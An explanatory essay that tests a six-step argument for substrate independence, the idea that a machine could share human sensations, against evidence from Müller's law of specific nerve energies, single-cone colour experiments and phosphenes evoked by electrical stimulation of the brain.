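# Does the physical hardware matter for subjective experience? Sensations, the brain and substrate independence

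## The argument and the terms it uses

Pressing gently on the side of a closed eye in complete darkness makes a person see light. An oval or quarter-moon spot appears within a fifth of a second and then spreads across the whole visual field, according to a historical account in a volume edited by Henkes and Zrenner. Physiologists call this a phosphene, a light that a person sees although no light enters the eye. Alcmaeon of Croton, a Greek physician of the sixth and fifth centuries BC, knew of the effect and concluded that the eye contains fire.

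In the modern explanation, pressure stretches the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, and the stretch excites cells there whose activity travels towards the brain (*A framework for the first-person internal sensation of visual perception in mammals*). In *Responses of retinal ganglion cells to eyeball deformation*, Grüsser, Grüsser-Cornehls and colleagues recorded from single nerve cells of anesthetized cats in total darkness. When they indented the eyeball, most of the cells that normally fire at a spot of light became active, and the cells that normally fire when a spot darkens became less active. The cat's brain therefore received roughly the signals that a real light produces.

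Many people reason that if a thumb and a lamp can produce the same kind of sensation, the sensation seems to depend on what happens in the nervous system. And if it depends on how nerve cells affect one another, they argue, a machine whose parts affected one another in the same way might see light too. This last inference relies on what philosophers call substrate independence, the claim that a system's experiences do not depend on its material, provided that its parts interact in the right way. The full argument has six steps.

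1. Whatever excites a sensory pathway, the sensation is of the same kind.
2. Exciting the brain directly, with no sense organ involved, also produces sensations.
3. So brain activity fixes the sensation.
4. What fixes it, within that activity, is the pattern of processing and not the material.
5. Other hardware could realize that pattern.
6. So other hardware could have the same sensation.

Experiments bear directly on the first two steps. The first comes from the physiologist Johannes Müller's law of specific sense energies, which the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science summarizes as the rule that each nerve responds to stimuli only in its own way. For the second, *Phosphenes and the effects of charged particles on the visual system* reports that phosphenes can start at any point in the visual system, including the cortex. The third step generalizes from such cases. Saying that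 brain activity fixes a sensation means that, given the same activity, the person would have the same sensation whatever was happening at the eye or the skin.

With the fourth step the argument leaves the laboratory, and its key words need exact senses.

### Qualia, substrates and functional organization

A quale (plural qualia) is the felt quality of an experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. Philosophers mostly explain the idea by example. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks readers to pinch the back of a hand and notice the sting, or to hum a tune silently. He contrasts such states with mental processes that have no felt quality, such as the early visual processing that extracts an object's shape from the light on the retina. Researchers have not agreed on any measurements that would definitively show whether experience is present,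 so nobody can settle the sixth step by measuring a machine.

The substrate of a process is the physical material and mechanisms in which it takes place, such as neurons with their membranes and chemical messengers, or silicon transistors. Almost everyone in this debate agrees that experience has some physical basis. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) asks which physical properties give rise to it. Some theorists have proposed biochemical properties and others quantum-mechanical ones. Chalmers proposes functional organization, the abstract pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts.

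He defines it by the number of components, the number of possible states for each component, and a set of dependency relations. These relations specify how each component's next state depends on the earlier states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on the components. The definition specifies nothing else about the components.

A toy system makes this concrete. It has three components, A, B and C, each of which is either on or off. A is on if the input was on a moment earlier. B is on if A was on a moment earlier. C is on if A and B were both on a moment earlier, and the output follows C. Suppose that all three start in the off state and the input stays on for two moments:

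| Moment | Input | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | off | off | off |
| 1 | on | on | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on | off |
| 3 | off | off | on | on |
| 4 | off | off | off | off |

If the input lasts only one moment, A and B are never on together and C stays off, so the system detects inputs that last at least two moments. Three neurons could realize this organization, and so could three electrical relays, or three people with flags who watch one another and follow the rules. Each system needs three parts whose causal relations match the rules, including the rules for inputs that never arrive.

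Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share an organization and are in corresponding states. Chalmers requires corresponding states because a sleeping twin might share his organization but would not share his experiences. His principle of organizational invariance is that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences of exactly the same quality.

The principle applies only at a fine enough grain of description. One could replace A, B and C with a single part that has eight possible states, one for each combination of on and off. It would turn the same inputs into the same outputs, but it would not contain three parts acting on one another. Chalmers asks for a grain fine enough to determine a system's behavioral dispositions, and for the brain he works mostly with individual neurons. The eight-state part is a reason to take the choice of neurons seriously, because a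 one-part description also determines the behavior but leaves out all the interactions between parts.

The sixth step, that other hardware could have the same sensation, can fail in two ways. A silicon isomorph of a person looking at a tomato might have no experience at all, which philosophers call absent qualia. Or it might have the kind of experience the person has when looking at the sky, which they call inverted qualia.

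### Role and realizer

A thermostat switches the heating on when the room cools below a set temperature. This pattern of causes and effects is its role. The realizer is the mechanism that fills the role, such as a metal strip that bends as it cools or an electronic sensor. Only the role matters for keeping a room warm. The fourth step amounts to the claim that experience is like room heating in this respect.

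The philosopher Ned Block has used the distinction between role and realizer to argue that the realizer may matter to experience. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which sorts theories of consciousness into a taxonomy, builds on his distinction and separates two ways a realizer might matter. It might matter directly, because it is part of what the experience consists in, or indirectly, because under the laws of nature only that realizer can fill the role. If neurons matter directly, the argument's fourth step is false. If they matter only because nothing else can fill their role, the pattern may still fix the sensation, and the false step is the fifth, that other hardware could realize the pattern.

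### Natural and logical possibility

The word "could" in the last two steps is also ambiguous, since it can refer to logical or natural possibility. Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and naturally possible if the actual laws of nature permit it. For example, a dropped stone that falls upwards is logically possible but naturally impossible.

The argument concerns natural possibility, meaning what the laws of nature allow. Many people can imagine a silicon isomorph of a human being with no experience, and Chalmers grants that the scenario is intelligible. But he denies that this settles anything about the actual world, just as the intelligibility of a world without relativity does not refute Einstein. Equally, the laws of nature may forbid a conscious robot even if it is easy to imagine one.

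The argument's conclusion is more modest than it may look. A person can hold that, as a law of nature, the right organization always brings experience with it, without holding that experience is nothing more than organization. Chalmers calls this position nonreductive functionalism and notes that it is compatible with some forms of both dualism and physicalism.

### Three strengths of substrate independence

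*Energy requirements undermine substrate independence and mind-body functionalism* dates the phrase "substrate independence" to after 2000 and treats it as a newer name for functionalism, the view that something is a pain or a thought because of its function, not because of what it is made of. Writers use the phrase for claims of quite different strength.

The weakest version of substrate independence is that some material other than living neurons could produce subjective experience. Even the philosopher John Searle, the best-known critic of the idea that computers think by running programs, allows in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that "chemical principles" other than the human ones might produce consciousness, and he calls the matter an empirical question. Ten years later, in Scientific American, he allowed that silicon chips and vacuum tubes might too.

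A stronger claim is that any material with the same fine-grained functional organization would give rise to the same experience. This is Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance, and the six-step argument depends on it.

The strongest claim, which philosophers usually call computational functionalism, is that running the right program is enough for subjective experience, on any machine that can run it. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) define this view as the thesis that computational organization determines consciousness, and they concede that nobody has settled exactly what "computational organization" covers. It could mean only the mapping from inputs to outputs, or it could mean the particular method a system uses to produce outputs from inputs, in which case two programs that sort the same list in different ways would have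 different computational organizations.

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, assumes an "attenuated" version of substrate independence that he describes as quite widely accepted. He assumes that experience would arise if a computer copied the computational processes of a human brain in fine detail, for instance down to individual synapses, the junctions between neurons. He does not assume that a program would be conscious just because it behaved like a human in every situation. Chemicals such as neurotransmitters may matter a great deal on this view, but they affect experience only through their effect on the computation.

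The stronger-sounding claims here do not always imply the weaker ones. Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that organizational invariance is only the conditional claim that if a system has the same organization, it has the same experiences. This could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and their supporting cells to have that organization. In that case, organizational invariance would be true, but the weakest claim, that some other material would suffice, would be false. The fifth step of the argument is meant to rule out this possibility, and it needs separate support.

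There is also a gap between organization and program. An ordinary processor can run the toy system by calculating the new values of A, B and C one after another and storing them in memory. The program and its outputs are correct, but one arithmetic unit does all the calculations, and it is debatable whether the three memory locations act on one another as three relays would. Searle rejects the strongest claim, arguing that running a program is never sufficient by itself for a mind.

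The strongest claim also leaves open whether digital computers can be conscious. Campero and colleagues observe that someone could accept computational functionalism and still deny that digital machines can be conscious, because they think the relevant computation is analog, with continuously varying quantities. Someone else could reject computational functionalism but accept digital consciousness, provided that the hardware meets some further physical condition.

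### Accepting the first three steps and rejecting the fourth

A gas ring burns with the same blue flame whether a match, a spark or a hot wire lights it. We could fairly conclude that the flame depends on what happens at the ring and not on what lit it, but this gives us no reason to think the gas is dispensable.

The phosphene experiments have the same limit. Experimenters replace light with pressure or electric current, but living neurons respond every time. Pattern and material always occur together, so the results cannot show which of the two the sensation depends on. This is not evidence against the fourth step, but it means the step needs a separate argument. The best-known candidates are thought experiments in which silicon chips replace a person's neurons one at a time.

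Searle is the clearest example of someone who accepts the first three steps and goes no further. He states them strongly in *The Problem of Consciousness*, writing that the nervous system converts all stimuli into varying rates of neuron firing, and that these firings cause everything from the smell of a flower to the sound of a symphony. The same essay lists the attempt to analyze consciousness computationally among the most common mistakes about it. In 1980 he had already remarked that many AI researchers were shocked by his suggestion that mental phenomena might depend on the physical and chemical properties of brains.

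Other philosophers and scientists resist the fourth step for related reasons. Schwitzgebel names the neuroscientist Anil Seth, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith and Block as prominent defenders of biological views, which hold that experience may require something that living things have and silicon chips lack. Block has long argued that consciousness involves more than functional inputs and outputs. Godfrey-Smith (2023) doubts that experience like his own could exist in a variety of non-biological forms.

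Mogensen sketches how such a view can hold that experience is based in the brain and that organization matters too. Water is the liquid phase of H2O, and no other clear, drinkable liquid would count as water. Similarly, an experience might be a certain organization *of neural tissue*, so the same organization in silicon would not be that experience.

Defenders of integrated information theory reject the fourth step for reasons that don't depend on biology. They hold that consciousness depends on a system's physical cause-effect structure, and that two computationally equivalent systems can differ in that structure. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) calls this the strongest substrate objection, and replies that anyone who thinks the substrate matters must identify the causal role it plays in consciousness.

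## The same nerve gives the same kind of sensation

The first step of the argument comes from Johannes Müller's law of the senses. Otis (2004), in *Johannes Müller*, traces the law to Müller's 1826 book comparing vision in humans and animals. Müller set it out fully in his *Handbuch der Physiologie des Menschen* (1833–1840), whose fifth book opens with ten numbered principles. English writers usually call it the law of specific nerve energies. Edgar, in *The Physiology of the Sense Organs and Early Neo-Kantian Conceptions of Objectivity*, explains that Müller used "energy" in an archaic sense, for the quality that distinguishes the sensations of one sense from those of another.

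Müller modelled the law on the nerves that move muscles. Charles Bell and François Magendie had distinguished the spinal nerves that carry sensation from those that carry movement. Critics questioned Magendie's methods, and according to *Johannes Müller* (Thomas, 2019), Müller settled the matter with experiments on frogs. *Realism without tears II* (Isaac, 2019) reports that a frog's thigh muscle contracts whether the experimenter scrapes its motor nerve with a pin, shocks the nerve, holds a candle flame to it or pours alkali on it. Müller reasoned that a sensory nerve also has one kind of effect, whatever excites it. That effect is a sensation, so only the nerve's owner can observe it.

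### One cause with many effects, one effect with many causes

Some of Müller's examples for the eye and the ear fit into a grid:

| Cause | Through the eye | Through the ear |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical force | colors | ringing |
| Electric current | a flash | ringing |
| Inflammation around the nerve | flashes | ringing and humming |
| A narcotic in the blood | sparks | ringing |

Each row shows one cause producing two kinds of sensation, and each column shows four causes producing the same kind. Isaac (2019), in *Realism without tears I*, calls this a double dissociation between cause and sensation and considers it the empirical core of the law.

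Nobody doubts the rows, since the same battery touched the eye and the ear. The columns depend on judging two sensations to be of the same kind, and the psychologist J. W. Bridges disputed that judgment in 1912. A battery on the tongue, for example, does not taste much like chocolate cake. Bridges held that people can always tell a sensation with an unusual cause from an ordinary one.

Isaac doubts this, because someone with ringing ears may think that something in the room is humming. He also points to a test that psychologists already use, in which two sensations are of the same kind if people can consistently judge how similar they are. In 2009 Lier, Vergeer and Anstis asked people to adjust part of a screen until its color matched an afterimage, the patch of color that lingers after a person stares at something bright. People could do it, so by this test the color of an afterimage is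 the same kind of property as the color of a lit surface. Some of Müller's own examples have never been tested this way, partly for safety reasons. The physicist Johann Ritter gave electric shocks to all five of his sense organs, and there is evidence that this contributed to his early death.

Pain was hard to fit into Müller's scheme. He recognized only five senses and classed pain as touch, but eyes and ears can hurt too. He explained this by saying that nerves of touch run in or near every sense organ.

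### Do we perceive only our nerves?

A vibrating tuning fork held against the skin causes a tickle there, but no sensation of tone. Müller argued that the quality of the tone must therefore come from something the auditory nerve has and the nerves of the skin lack. He concluded that we are conscious of a state of the nerve, triggered by an outside event, and not of a quality of the outside object. Strictly speaking, someone who lays a hand on a table feels only the part of the skin that the table touches.

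Isaac argues that Müller was a structural realist, someone who thinks we can know how outside things are related but not what they are like in themselves. Some of Müller's own supporters instead read him as cutting people off from the world altogether. Müller's main example of what we can know is extension, the way things occupy space. We see a triangle as an arrangement of colors and feel it as an arrangement of pressures. The colors and pressures depend on the nerves, but the arrangement is the same in both senses, and Müller took this as evidence that it belongs to the triangle. He therefore expected that a person blind from birth, who knew triangles by touch, would recognize one by sight on gaining vision.

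The six-step argument requires only that the quality of a sensation be independent of the kind of outside cause, which the grid supports directly. Müller's conclusion that we perceive our own nerves is a much stronger claim, since nerve activity might instead be what we perceive things *with*. The psychologist James Gibson made a related complaint in 1966. He regarded cases like the pressed eyeball as marginal, and held that in ordinary life people pick up patterns and changes that specify their causes, whichever nerves are firing.

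Müller's law implies that the contents of the mind share no qualities with outside objects and are only arbitrary signs of them. Teleological behaviorists argue that this is inconsistent both with the theory that mental events are identical with brain events and with theories of a non-physical mind. They instead identify a person's mind with the correlation, over time, between the person's overt behavior and the objects around them. They keep a revised version of the law in which the mind exists at the border between the body and the world.

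If behaviorists are right, the argument's third step is false, because brain activity alone would not determine a sensation. But phosphenes are awkward for this view, because the person's behavior has no real light to correlate with. A behaviorist would have to say that the sensation depends on the person's past interactions with real lights.

### From special energies to ordinary impulses

Müller's seventh principle leaves open whether the quality of a sensation comes from the nerve itself or from the part of the brain or spinal cord that the nerve reaches. His own evidence favored the brain. One patient had visions after surgeons removed his eye, and amputees felt pain in limbs they no longer had. Isaac suggests that Müller was cautious because scientists had recently rejected phrenology, which assigned mental faculties to separate regions of the brain, along with the general idea of specialized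 brain regions. That general idea regained acceptance only in the 1860s.

Müller's followers disagreed about why the senses differ in quality. Ernst Mach and Ewald Hering thought the nerves of different senses must contain different substances, since nothing else would explain the differences. Müller's students Hermann von Helmholtz and Emil du Bois-Reymond instead emphasized the places in the brain where the nerves end.

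Helmholtz also extended the law, as Natanson had proposed in 1844. Müller had assigned one characteristic quality to each sense, and Helmholtz assigned one to each type of nerve within a sense. Under this scheme, color vision has three types of nerve, each with its own primitive sensation, and hearing has more than four thousand. Touch divides into separate nerves for pressure, heat, cold and pain, so pain no longer has to count as a kind of touch. The extended law is much stronger than the original, because it implies that exciting one type of color nerve without the other two would produce a sensation of its own.

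The first recordings from single nerve fibers discredited the idea of special substances in the nerves. In his Nobel Lecture, *The Activity of the Nerve Fibres*, the British physiologist Edgar Adrian (1932) describes how he and Yngve Zotterman made them. They cut away at a small frog muscle until it contained only one sense organ, then stretched the muscle and recorded the signals in the fiber leading from that organ. The signals were far too small for earlier instruments, so they used a valve amplifier. A record from a stretched muscle shows impulses of constant size and duration, whose rate starts at about 10 a second and rises to 50 or more as the stretch increases.

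Other fibers worked the same way. H. K. Hartline recorded from a light-sensitive organ in the eye of the horseshoe crab, and Adrian calls the result a fairly close copy of the discharge from the frog's muscle. Even the impulses that drive the breathing muscles were almost indistinguishable from those the sense organs of the lungs send back.

So light and stretch reach the nervous system in the same form. A fiber can vary only the number and timing of its impulses, so it can't carry a special energy of light or sound. The difference between seeing and hearing must depend on where the impulses go, or on the pattern they form over time and across many fibers. *The science of life*, an illustrated guide to biology, emphasizes connections, since an impulse from the root of a hair goes to a center that interprets it as touch, and an impulse from the eye goes to a different center.

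Adrian's equipment could not yet record from the very thin fibers that probably carry pain. His evidence also covered only the nerve fibers, not the brain cells that receive their signals. The cells that receive signals from the eye might still differ chemically from those that receive signals from the ear, in which case Hering's special substances would be in the brain instead of the nerves. The discovery makes the argument's fourth step, that the pattern matters and the material does not, more tempting but does not establish it.

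### Wundt's objections

Decades before these recordings, the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt had rejected the law outright. Wundt, in *Outlines of Psychology* (1897), gives three reasons.

Wundt's first reason is that the eye and the ear developed from simpler organs like the skin, which he thought could happen only if stimuli modified the organs they acted on. The processes inside a sense organ must then have varied with the kind of stimulus, and any fixed quality came later. His second reason is that a single point on the retina can give sensations of every color and brightness, but the eye does not have nearly that many kinds of element. Third, people born blind or deaf have no sensations of light or sound, as far as anyone knows, even if the nerves and brain centers were originally present. Wundt inferred that a nerve cannot give sensations of light until light has acted on the eye for long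 enough.

In his own account, the quality of a sensation depends mainly on the physical stimulus and secondarily on how the organ has adapted to it. Pressing on the eye produces a sensation of light because the eye adapted to light.

The objection from counting now looks weak, because a few types of cell can produce many colors if later cells compare their activity. The evolutionary objection may be right about how the senses arose, but a pathway shaped by past stimuli can still respond in one way to whatever excites it now. The case of people born blind is harder to dismiss. It suggests that exciting a nerve is not enough unless the system behind the nerve has developed normally, and a defender of the first step should accept that restriction. Wundt also asserted that electric currents produce sensations of light only at the retina and not at the optic nerve. That is hard to reconcile with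 phosphenes that start in the cortex, well beyond both.

### A color that ordinary light cannot produce

Helmholtz's version of the law predicts what should happen if someone excites only one type of color receptor. These receptors, the cones, come in three types, S, M and L, sensitive to short, medium and long wavelengths. The M cones' range lies between the other two, which together cover it completely, so any light that excites M cones also excites L cones, S cones or both. In ordinary vision, the brain never receives a signal from M cones alone. *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (Fong, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to produce such a signal.

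The researchers first mapped between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in a patch of each participant's retina and identified each cone's type. During the experiment, they imaged the retina with nearly invisible infrared light so that a computer could follow the eye's constant small movements. A visible laser then delivered about 100,000 tiny doses of light a second, each aimed at a particular cone. The participant looked at a fixed point and saw a colored square 4 degrees to the side of it. The square was 0.9 degrees wide, a little less than twice the width of the full moon. The researchers used the name "olo" for the color they aimed to produce by exciting only M cones.

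Five people took part, four men and a woman, aged 30 to 57. Three had coauthored the paper and knew the purpose of the study, but not which condition they were seeing. The other two belonged to a participating laboratory and did not know the purpose.

In the color-matching test, participants saw the laser square and an adjustable square in turn at the same place, and turned dials until the two looked the same. They made 222 matches. In the key comparison, the adjustable square used light of nearly a single wavelength, which is as saturated as ordinary colors get. Every participant had to add white to olo before it would match, and the matching wavelengths, between 501 and 512 nanometers, look teal. Undiluted olo is therefore more saturated than any teal that ordinary light can produce. Participants described it as "teal" or "green, a little blue" and rated its saturation 4 out of 4, compared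 with an average of 2.9 for the nearest single-wavelength colors.

The researchers mixed in control trials in which each dose of light landed about two cones away from its target. The laser and the intended colors were unchanged, but the matches shifted towards the laser's ordinary color.

Another experiment used a 543-nanometer laser, which ordinarily looks green, to draw red lines and moving red dots on an olo background. The red shapes and the background differed only in which cones the laser aimed at. All five participants could reliably report the tilt of the line and the direction the dot rotated, but when the aim shifted, they could only guess.

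These results strongly support the first step. Light of a single wavelength looked orange, yellow, green or blue-green depending on which cells it reached, so the wavelength did not determine the color. Three of the five participants were authors, which would be a worry if the case rested on their descriptions of a wonderful new color. But participants also had to report the tilt of a line, which enthusiasm would not help them do, and the authors could not do it either once the aim had shifted.

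The experiment was not a pure test of Helmholtz's prediction, however, because Fong and colleagues estimate that only a third of the light that the cones captured stayed in the targeted cones, and the rest leaked into neighboring cones. The olo that people saw was therefore somewhere between the color that M cones alone would produce and the laser's own color, and nobody yet knows what M cones alone would produce. Even with perfect aim, color matching can only locate olo among the other colors a person can see. It cannot show whether olo looks the same to two people.

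### Why a single cone does not have its own color

Helmholtz's scheme is hard to reconcile with experiments that excite one cone at a time. As *It's not easy seeing green* explains, a single cone cannot distinguish a change in the wavelength of light from a change in its intensity. A weak light at a wavelength the cone absorbs well can affect it in the same way as a strong light at a wavelength it absorbs poorly. Color vision therefore depends on comparing signals from different cones.

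Schmidt, Sabesan and colleagues (2018), in *Sensations from a single M-cone depend on the activity of surrounding S-cones*, aimed spots of light at individual cones and asked people what color they saw. The light consistently looked white when it hit most L and M cones, but repeatedly had a hue when it hit a smaller group. What a person saw when light hit one M cone depended partly on the S cones around it. Schmidt, Boehm and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial summation of individual cones in human color vision*, found that a cone's type did predict the color people reported, but cones of the same type varied considerably.

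The first step is therefore safer as a claim about a whole sense than about a single receptor. Whatever excites the eye, the sensation is visual, but its particular visual quality depends on the activity of neighboring cells. This favors the view that patterns of activity matter.

Even all the input from the eyes may not determine what a person experiences. The Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent box, seems to flip between two orientations while the drawing stays the same. For this reason, Isaac rejects the claim that exciting a given nerve always has the same conscious effect. He accepts only the weaker claim that the nerve always makes the same contribution to the processing that follows. If he is right, the difference between the two ways of seeing the cube arises in the brain.

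## Sensations produced by stimulating the brain

When drugs fail to control epilepsy, a surgeon may remove the piece of cortex where the seizures start. The surgeon must first find out which nearby areas the patient needs for speech, movement and the senses, and can do this by passing electric current into the brain while the patient is awake. Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon in Montreal, stimulated one spot after another and asked his patients what they noticed. According to W. W. Norton's *Stimulation of the Conscious Human Brain*, current in the visual area produced flashes of light, color and abstract patterns. Current in the strip of cortex that serves touch produced tingling, quivering or pressure in various parts of the body.

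The second step of the argument is that stimulating the brain directly produces sensations without involving a sense organ. Penfield's patients were generally not blind, so a better test would be to stimulate the brain of someone whose eyes no longer work.

### Phosphenes in people who are blind

Brindley and Lewin (1968), in *The sensations produced by electrical stimulation of the visual cortex*, reported placing electrodes against the back of a 52-year-old blind woman's right hemisphere. They connected the electrodes to implanted radio receivers so that a radio signal could switch on a chosen electrode. The array had 80 electrodes, according to *Current status of artificial vision by electrocortical stimulation*.

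The woman saw lights in the left half of her visual field, which the right hemisphere serves. A typical electrode produced one very small spot of white light, always in the same place, though some produced several spots or a small cloud. The light usually vanished as soon as the current stopped, but after strong stimulation it sometimes persisted for up to two minutes.

Neurologists had already mapped the visual cortex by comparing soldiers' head wounds with the blind areas in their vision. Brindley and Lewin's weak currents produced spots roughly where this map predicts. The woman could easily distinguish spots from electrodes 2.4 millimeters apart, and using several electrodes together produced simple, predictable patterns.

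When she deliberately moved her eyes, the spots moved with them, even though the electrodes stayed in place. A phosphene's apparent position in the room therefore depends on where the eyes are pointing as well as on which cells the current excites. The brain presumably combines the two.

Later researchers inserted fine electrodes into the cortex, which takes much less current than stimulating it from the surface. Schmidt, Bak and colleagues (1996), in *Feasibility of a visual prosthesis for the blind*, tried this with a 42-year-old woman who had been totally blind from glaucoma for 22 years. She saw phosphenes when they stimulated her cortex through 34 of the 38 electrodes.

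### An array of 96 electrodes

*Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array* (Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues, 2021) describes more fully what such a person sees. It reports a six-month trial with a 57-year-old woman who had been unable to perceive any light for 16 years. An array of 96 electrodes covered a patch of her visual cortex less than 4 millimeters across.

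Like many blind people, she already saw phosphenes sometimes. Just after the operation, they appeared every five to ten seconds, and she needed two months of almost daily sessions to learn which lights came from the electrodes. The researchers then tested her with 1,000 real stimulations and 500 shams, in which a tone signaled a stimulation but no current flowed. She reported a phosphene on 947 of the real trials and 23 of the shams.

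Of the 96 electrodes, 88 reliably produced phosphenes. The mean threshold, the current at which she saw a light half the time, was 66.8 microamperes, while electrodes on the surface of the cortex typically need thousands. Her phosphenes were usually white and looked like pinpoints at arm's length. More current through one electrode made the light brighter but not larger.

Neighboring electrodes, 0.4 millimeters apart, occasionally produced two distinct spots at once, and no smaller separation did. When the researchers stimulated 50 pairs at various separations, she saw a single, larger spot about three-quarters of the time. But if the second electrode of a neighboring pair fired more than a quarter of a second after the first, she saw two spots 90% of the time.

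With up to 16 electrodes active together, she could see lines and some letters. She distinguished horizontal from vertical lines on 81% of trials overall and on every trial in later sessions. When choosing between two letters, such as i and L or C and V, she was right more than 70% of the time. The researchers also connected the array to a camera on a pair of glasses. After training, she pointed correctly on all 150 trials to a white square shown in one of four places on a screen. Her average time fell from 8.6 to 5.4 seconds.

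But many arrangements of electrodes didn't look like any letter, and one unexpectedly looked like an L. In Scientific American's *Electrodes That Stimulate the Brain Reveal the Roots of Conscious Experience*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch warns against thinking of phosphenes as pixels. He describes a participant in another study who saw a separate spot for each of five electrodes, but two large blobs when researchers activated all five together. When the researchers instead activated electrodes in sequence, as if tracing a letter on someone's palm, participants could recognize shapes such as Z and N.

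In *A virtual patient simulation*, Fine and Boynton (2024) built a computer model of the visual cortex that predicts what people in earlier studies saw. Their simulations suggest that the organization of the cortex will limit the quality of artificial sight for the foreseeable future, even with better electrodes.

The array in the 2021 trial also recorded from nearby neurons, and these recordings bear on the argument's third step, that brain activity determines the sensation. In one test, the researchers stimulated an electrode ten times in the same way. The neurons around it fired more each time, but the woman saw a phosphene only on the last four. In 16% of the trials with several electrodes, she reported a weak light even though firing fell at every electrode.

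So the firing that the electrodes recorded did not determine what she saw. This does not refute the third step, which concerns the activity of the whole brain. The electrodes may have missed the relevant neurons, or activity elsewhere in the brain may have affected what she saw.

### The size and color of a phosphene

A phosphene tends to cover the part of the visual field to which the stimulated site normally responds. Winawer and Parvizi (2016), in *Linking Electrical Stimulation of Human Primary Visual Cortex*, studied four sighted patients with electrodes in the primary visual cortex, or V1, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. They showed each patient moving patterns and recorded which part of the visual field made each of five sites respond. A day or two later, they stimulated the same sites and asked the patients to outline what they saw on a laptop screen. Nobody reported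 a phosphene on any of the 13 sham trials. At four of the five sites, the outlines overlapped well with the region identified from the recordings. The fifth site responded to the very center of gaze, where the recordings were too imprecise for a fair comparison.

Phosphenes grew as Winawer and Parvizi delivered more electric charge. They were also much larger at sites that serve the edge of the visual field, and for a given charge their areas differed by a factor of about 1,000. This is because V1 has much more tissue for the center of gaze than for the edges, so patches of cortex of the same size cover a tiny region at the center and a wide region further out. The researchers used maps of each patient's V1 to convert the phosphenes' outlines into areas of cortex. These areas also grew with charge, but they did not depend on which part of the visual field the site served.

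The size of a phosphene therefore depends on how much cortex the current affects and how much of the visual field that cortex serves. Winawer and Parvizi inferred the affected area from the patients' drawings rather than measuring it directly. But the inferred areas were similar even for sites with very different phosphenes, which would be a strange coincidence if their explanation were wrong.

Size is a spatial property, and the rule does not explain why the patients saw light instead of hearing a tone. Color is closer to what philosophers mean by a quale. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, describe a patient with an electrode over an area that responds to color. Stimulating that site made the patient see a "blue, purple colour", and the same site responded most strongly when the patient looked at blue-purple things.

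Other sites have given less consistent results. The same review reports that stimulating face-responsive areas made some patients hallucinate faces or briefly lose the ability to name familiar ones. In another study, stimulating such an area produced a simple phosphene or nothing. Brindley and Lewin's patient saw white spots, but others have seen vivid reds and greens, or colors that seemed to come "from another world". *Electrical stimulation of the human visual cortex* (Talalla, 1974) describes multicolored haloes and reports that stimulation never produced more than one phosphene at a time.

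Some of this variation may come from the position of the electrodes, the pattern of pulses or changes in the cortex after years of blindness. Experimenters are much better at predicting roughly where a person will see a phosphene than what it will look like.

### Touch in the hand and a map of the cortex

Electrically stimulating the brain's touch area produces sensations that seem to be in the body, not in the head. After a neurologist stimulated one patient's brain at Stanford, the patient said their fingers were "still tingling, like little needles", though nothing had touched them. *Modulating Brain Activity with Invasive Brain–Computer Interface* notes that researchers have begun to stimulate this area to restore the sense of touch.

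The Stanford patient was one of 67 people with epilepsy in the largest such study described here. In *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation*, Fox, Baek and colleagues (2020) collected the results of stimulating 1,537 sites across the cortex. They left out sites with epileptic activity and assigned the rest to seven networks, which are groups of areas whose activity tends to rise and fall together.

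| Network | Commonly associated with | Sites tested | Sites with an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somatomotor | touch and movement | 291 | 55% |
| Visual | sight | 182 | 52% |
| Salience | noticing what is important | 210 | 50% |
| Dorsal attention | directing attention | 71 | 39% |
| Frontoparietal | controlling complex tasks | 169 | 32% |
| Limbic | emotion and motivation | 195 | 24% |
| Default | memory and mind-wandering | 419 | 21% |

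An "effect" was anything the patient reported or the researchers could see, including muscle twitches and interrupted speech, so these rates cover more than sensations. The kind of effect also depended on the network. In the visual network, 87% of effects were visual, and in the somatomotor network, 89% involved bodily feeling or movement. Effects in the default and limbic networks were rarer but more varied, and included emotions and memories. One patient smelled something like nail polish, and another saw the doctor's nose sag to one side.

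The researchers also ran 116 sham stimulations. Patients reported an effect on 11 of them, and a single patient accounted for five of those.

### Why most sites are silent

Stimulation had no noticeable effect at 964 of the 1,537 sites. These "silent" sites are much more common in some networks than in others, and weak current does not explain the difference. When nothing happened, the neurologist raised the current step by step within safe limits. The highest current used at silent sites averaged 6.5 milliamperes, while 4.7 was enough at the average responsive site. Fox and colleagues suspect, however, that the safety limits keep the overall response rate low.

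They offer a more interesting explanation for the differences between networks. In visual and touch cortex, neighboring neurons respond to similar things, so a pulse that directly affects about half a million cells can produce a fairly coherent signal, such as a light in one place. Neurons in higher areas respond to complicated mixtures of perception, action and intention, so exciting many neighboring ones at once may produce no coherent signal. Higher areas also have many long-distance connections, which may quickly disperse the effect of the current.

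Patients may also miss some effects, because a faint thought or memory is easy to mistake for one's own. Fox and colleagues consider this an unlikely explanation for such large differences, partly because patients so rarely reported effects on sham trials. But sham trials only show whether patients report imagined effects. A patient who mentioned only strong sensations would report nothing on sham trials and could still miss many subtle changes.

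Koch draws the bolder conclusion that the silent regions at the front of the brain have little to do with consciousness. Raccah, Block and Fox (2021) make a more careful case in *Does the Prefrontal Cortex Play an Essential Role in Consciousness?*. Some theories hold that a person consciously sees a face only if the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobe, represents that face or broadcasts information about it to the rest of the brain. If so, stimulating a patient's prefrontal cortex while the patient looks at the doctor should change how the doctor looks to the patient. Raccah and colleagues find no evidence of such changes. Stimulating the lower and inner parts of the prefrontal cortex does produce emotions, smells and hallucinations, but these have no clear relation to what the patient is perceiving.

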